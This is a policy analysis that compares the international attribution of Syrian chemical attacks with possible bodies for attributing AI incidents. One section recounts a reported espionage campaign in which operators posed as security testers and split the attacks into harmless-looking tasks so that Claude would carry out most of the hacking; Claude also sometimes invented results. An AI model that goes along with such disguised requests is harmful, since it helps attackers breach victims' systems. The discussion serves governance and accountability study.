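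Syria's loss of voting rights was the first such penalty for an OPCW member, Newsday reported. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the penalty "largely symbolic", though it also sent a political signal. The OPCW had few other options. In November 2023 the Conference adopted measures against the transfer of chemicals and related materials that might end up as weapons, and urged the General Assembly and the Security Council to "advance accountability", according to the OPCW (2023). This returned the question of enforcement to the Security Council, where Russia had a veto.

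Punishing individuals requires a court. Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, and in 2014 Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have referred the war to it. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, responded in December 2016 by creating the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM). The IIIM collects and preserves evidence of serious crimes in Syria and prepares files for courts with jurisdiction, but it cannot bring charges. The IIT has to pass its information to the IIIM, so its findings can help prosecutors years later even if they have no immediate effect.

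In the most prominent national case, investigating judges in Paris issued arrest warrants in November 2023 for President Bashar al-Assad, his brother Maher and two generals over the August 2013 attack near Damascus. One of the generals was Bassam al-Hassan, whom Koblentz had found missing from the partnership's list five years earlier. France's highest court cancelled Assad's warrant in July 2025 because he had immunity as a sitting head of state when the judges issued it. He had since lost office, and the judges issued a new warrant within days. But he had fled to Russia, whose veto had ended the JIM, so arresting him there would require Russia's consent.

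The French case also concerns an attack that neither the JIM nor the IIT attributed. National courts can therefore pursue crimes outside an international body's mandate, but their progress is weak evidence that attribution by such a body leads to prosecution.

### After Assad

After Assad fell in December 2024, investigators soon gained access that earlier votes had failed to get them. The first IIT member to enter Syria went with the OPCW's Director-General in February 2025. That September, the new authorities gave the team documents on the Kafr Zita attack, the first time Syria had cooperated with an IIT investigation. Practical and security problems still kept the team from reaching the town, and the team's experts thought little evidence would remain there.

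OPCW teams also took samples at suspected weapons sites and interviewed former experts from the weapons programme. In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed a cache of chemical weapons that Assad's government had never declared (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026). In October the state news agency reported that Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents on the old programme (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026).

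The cache confirms the OPCW's long-held view that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and it undermines a defence that relied on Syria having given everything up. It does not show who carried out any particular attack.

On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. The 2021 decision required Syria to first complete all the measures that the Council had demanded, but Syria had not done so. Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, notes that 19 of 26 outstanding issues were still open ten days earlier. In November 2025 the Conference had made an exception that allowed the Council to take account of progress.

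This was a sensible exception, since the penalty now fell on a cooperating government. But it also shows a limit of penalties against states. Syria lost its vote for five years and then regained it, and neither change affected the people who planned and carried out the attacks. Syria was also poorly placed to try them for breaches of the convention, because by the end of July 2025 it had not yet passed the criminal legislation that the convention requires.

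### The same veto over North Korea

On 28 March 2024 Russia also ended the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea by vetoing its renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The sanctions had no end date and stayed in force, but the panel's mandate, like the JIM's, needed regular renewal.

That October, eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Koblentz had seen the appeal of small coalitions like this one, which can act quickly and can't be blocked by a hostile member, but he also called them a sign of weakness in the wider system.

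The new team has less legitimacy than the UN panel it replaced. The panel included a Russian and a Chinese expert, so neither government could easily dismiss its findings as the work of rivals. The eleven states behind the new team are the United States and its allies. The IIT is in a better position because Russia and Syria have both joined the treaty it works under, which obliges them to cooperate with the OPCW. Yet Assad's government ignored that obligation for as long as it was in power.

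A coalition can do somewhat better on enforcement, because its members can apply their own sanctions without anyone else's approval. The eleven states can punish companies that use their banks or ports to trade with North Korea, but they cannot make Russia stop buying North Korean shells.

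## What does the case imply for a body that attributes AI incidents?

Investigators of an AI incident would have to establish which system acted, who operated it and who directed the operation. For Khan Shaykhun, the JIM named the Syrian state and nothing more specific. An AI incident can also involve several countries, because a group in one state can rent a model from a company in another and use it against targets in a third.

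### Three levels of attribution

In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) set a separate test for each question. They were thinking of cyber weapons that can act without a human approving each attack.

- Technical attribution identifies the state whose system acted. It requires several independent forensic markers, such as code, infrastructure and timing, that all point to the same state.
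- Operational attribution identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system, using a record of the authorisation.
- Command attribution establishes that the commander who authorised the system knew, or should have known, what kind of acts it would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones.

A finding at one level does not imply a finding at another, and an accusation that combines several uncertain findings is less certain than any one of them. Suppose investigators are 99 per cent sure which system acted, 80 per cent sure which group operated it if they have identified the right system, and 60 per cent sure that a government directed the group if both earlier findings are correct. Their confidence in the whole accusation is 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 48 per cent.

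The operational and command tests are demanding. Malik and colleagues applied them to three well-known cyber operations, and on the public record none passed either test. One was NotPetya, self-spreading malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers, partly because the attackers had reused code and infrastructure from earlier operations. But no public document shows who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. An international body that waited for such a document would hardly ever name an operator. The JIM had no written order either, and reached its helicopter findings by elimination.

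The technical test has a different problem, because it depends on a state using its own system. If the attacker uses a commercial model, identifying the model may reveal nothing about who used it.

An investigator who calls hackers "state-sponsored" has not yet shown that the state is legally responsible. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state is responsible for what its own organs do, whether a person or a machine carries out the act. If the state works through a private group, the test is whether it had "effective control" of the operation. In 1986 the International Court of Justice decided that financing and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets, did not amount to such control.

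### Who holds the evidence

Developers hold most of the early evidence because they can see what people ask their models to do. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue for mandatory reporting, pointing out that developers also have the least incentive to report this evidence. The EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced models, SB 53, mostly require a report only after harm has occurred, but developers often cannot see harm that happens outside their own systems. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

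Cloud providers may know who rented the computers used in an incident. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to tell whether a company broke an international rule alone or with government backing. Cloud providers and host governments would have to report violations, and since they should notice one before any international inspector, their silence could indicate complicity. But a provider may simply have missed the violation, and a guilty government could report a private company to divert suspicion. The wider scheme also covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and an attacker who sends requests to a commercial model would normally use far less computing power.

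Intelligence agencies can see things that companies cannot. One case Gomez and colleagues examined was a series of Russian influence operations that used AI to mass-produce fake news. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the pattern, and Gomez and colleagues concluded that even complete data from every AI developer would not have exposed it.

No treaty obliges these companies and agencies to give their evidence to an international investigator. The OPCW could rely on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Nayak and colleagues found nothing equivalent for states that use AI in cyber attacks. European rules on AI and online platforms do not cover such attacks by states. The laws of war do bind states, but there is no court whose jurisdiction every state must accept. Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that would make states responsible for autonomous systems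 they authorise, but they do not set a standard of proof for attribution.

### Anthropic's accusation against a Chinese group

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude to spy. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them.

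The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but people chose the targets and approved the major steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

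The evidence about which system acted is strong. Anthropic had records of the requests, which at their peak arrived several times a second, too fast for a person to have typed each one. The human operators approved the break-ins, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take, so they could hardly claim that Claude had acted without their knowledge. But Anthropic did not name any of them, and "GTG-1002" is only its label for the group.

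Anthropic claimed "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers but did not explain how it had identified them, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. Anthropic also did not name the targets or publish evidence about who directed the group.

Asked about the accusation the next day, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the details, but rejected "groundless accusations" and said China opposed hacking, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025). His objection had some basis, since Anthropic had shown the public no evidence of a link to the Chinese state. The accusation could still be true, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect its methods. It did share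 information with the authorities and some of the targets, but outsiders cannot test the claim. Russia could dispute the JIM's findings in detail only because the JIM had published its evidence.

An independent inquiry would also need more than Anthropic's records. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so investigators would have to compare its output with the victims' systems. The group relied mostly on common open-source tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces than custom malware. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, since it used the same report to recommend AI for cyber defence.

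### Where a great power could stop an inquiry

If an international body had tried to investigate this campaign, China would have been the suspect, and the United States would have had jurisdiction over the company with the best evidence. Both have a veto in the Security Council, so either could have stopped the Council from creating the inquiry, or from renewing it if its mandate had an end date. The General Assembly could have created a body without the consent of either, as it did with the IIIM.

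Investigators might well have established what Claude did, because China could not have kept them away from Anthropic's records or from victims' networks in other countries. But China could have refused access to the people and offices that would show who gave the orders. The United States could also have withheld its own intelligence and stopped Anthropic from sharing its records. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This would help only if a treaty first obliged the state to cooperate.

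Publication is harder to stop. Russia could not block the Khan Shaykhun report, and Anthropic needed no one's vote to publish its accusation two months after detecting the campaign. A government can still weaken a report by classifying the evidence behind it, because readers then have to take the conclusion on trust.

Enforcement would again have depended on governments. China could have vetoed UN sanctions, though other countries could have imposed their own. Anthropic banned the operators' accounts but did not otherwise punish them. Nayak and colleagues studied eleven cyber operations that governments or others had attributed to states. They found that technical attribution was comparatively strong, but legal consequences and compensation were almost absent.

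Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, uses Syria to make a similar point about enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OPCW can inspect and report, but they rely largely on the Security Council and national governments to punish violations. Wasil mistakenly writes that Russia "lost its seat on the OPCW". It lost its seat on the Executive Council but remained a member of the organisation, with all the obligations of membership.

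The JIM's history suggests that a great power can end an investigation as well as block the penalties. This is a broader warning than the one Wasil gives, and he does not discuss the JIM. Applying it to AI is an inference from the Syrian case, but the voting rules that allowed the Russian veto have not changed.

### Four possible designs

| Design | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council body | Authority over all UN members, including the power to require access | Any permanent member can prevent it or block its renewal |
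| Treaty body with majority voting | No veto, permanent staff and members who have agreed to cooperate | It needs a treaty first, and great powers can stay out or ignore it |
| Coalition of willing states | A quick start, shared intelligence and members' own sanctions | Rivals will call it partisan, and it is unlikely to investigate its leading member |
| Non-state expert network | Freedom to start and publish without a government vote | No power to demand evidence or punish anyone |

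A Security Council body could work for an attack by criminals or terrorists whom no permanent member wants to protect. It would be nearly useless if the suspect were a permanent member, because that member could veto it.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari favour a treaty body in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time, and bilateral treaties 4.9 per cent. They argue that a neutral staff is easier to coordinate than hundreds of mutual inspections, and that states find its conclusions harder to dismiss as political. Russia still dismissed the JIM's conclusions, but it persuaded few other members of the Council.

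Andersson Sundén and colleagues' most useful idea is to let unusual patterns in computing trigger an inspection automatically. Under existing treaties, one state can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but they note that states tend not to do so when a great power backs the suspect. Under their proposal, a monitoring network would look for unusual patterns in data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use. No state would have to make an accusation, but inspectors would still need the suspect to let them in. Unusual computing also does not show who ordered an attack, and a campaign like the one Anthropic described might not look unusual.

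Staffing would be difficult too. By their figures, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

OpenAI supports something between a treaty body and a coalition. In May 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed a US-led global body that would include China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He compared it to the IAEA and suggested building it from the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up. White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

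In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Such a forum could punish a member by cutting off its access to the technology, without a Security Council vote. But neither proposal was for a body that attributes incidents, and American leadership would seriously handicap such a body. American companies would hold some of the most important evidence, and some of the incidents would involve their models. The United States could shield those companies, and China would have little reason to trust the findings.

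An expert network could start soonest. It could pool records from several developers and have independent laboratories check them. A possible first step is to use the eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. These include whether AI helped cause the incident, how severe the harm is and whether it is spreading across borders. Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents and rated five as serious enough to escalate, including the campaign Anthropic reported. They left out the actor's intent because investigators rarely know it at that stage. The FFM and the JIM divided their work in a similar way.

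However, the method's criteria follow existing legal exemptions for military AI, although they exclude no field of their own. The second step therefore excluded a case about targeting systems that the Israeli military reportedly used. An attribution body that copied those exemptions would miss many of the incidents for which states are most directly responsible.

For now, an expert network that passes its findings to a coalition is the most realistic arrangement, because neither the network nor the coalition needs a rival's vote. It would be much better at identifying systems than at proving who gave the orders. Governments could also agree in advance to make developers preserve their logs and a copy of the model after a serious incident. These could be as useful to later investigators as the stored cylinder from Kafr Zita. States might accept a duty to preserve evidence more readily than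 a body with the power to name them, because evidence can be preserved without accusing anyone.

### Where the comparison with Syria breaks down

Once the JIM found that Syria had dropped chlorine, there was little doubt that Syria had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. But no treaty bans espionage or the harmful use of AI in general. Even if a case against China had been proven, governments would still have argued about whether China had broken international law.

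Another difference, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, is that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyber weapon. This matters less for attribution than for routine inspection. The JIM could attribute attacks even when the weapon was an everyday chemical like chlorine, because it investigated how the chemical was used, not who possessed it. An AI body could do the same if governments first agreed which acts to forbid.

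Digital evidence can also be easier to fake than physical samples. The impurities in the Khan Shaykhun sarin would have been very hard to fake. A log can contain far more detail than a crater, but whoever controls it may be able to change it without leaving a trace. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate showing which model had produced an output. A limited version exists, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough to rely on. If an attacker runs a downloadable model on its own computers, the developer has no logs of that use.

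Time is a greater problem for AI than for chemical weapons. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An inquiry as slow as the one into Kafr Zita could end long after the developer had retired the model involved.

Finally, Russia was protecting an ally. In an AI case, the suspect might be a great power itself or one of its most important companies, which would give that power a stronger reason than Russia had to refuse an inquiry. But great powers also share an interest in preventing accidents and criminal attacks. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about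 serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. A government might use the channel to report an accident that threatened both countries, but it would have no reason to report an attack it had ordered.
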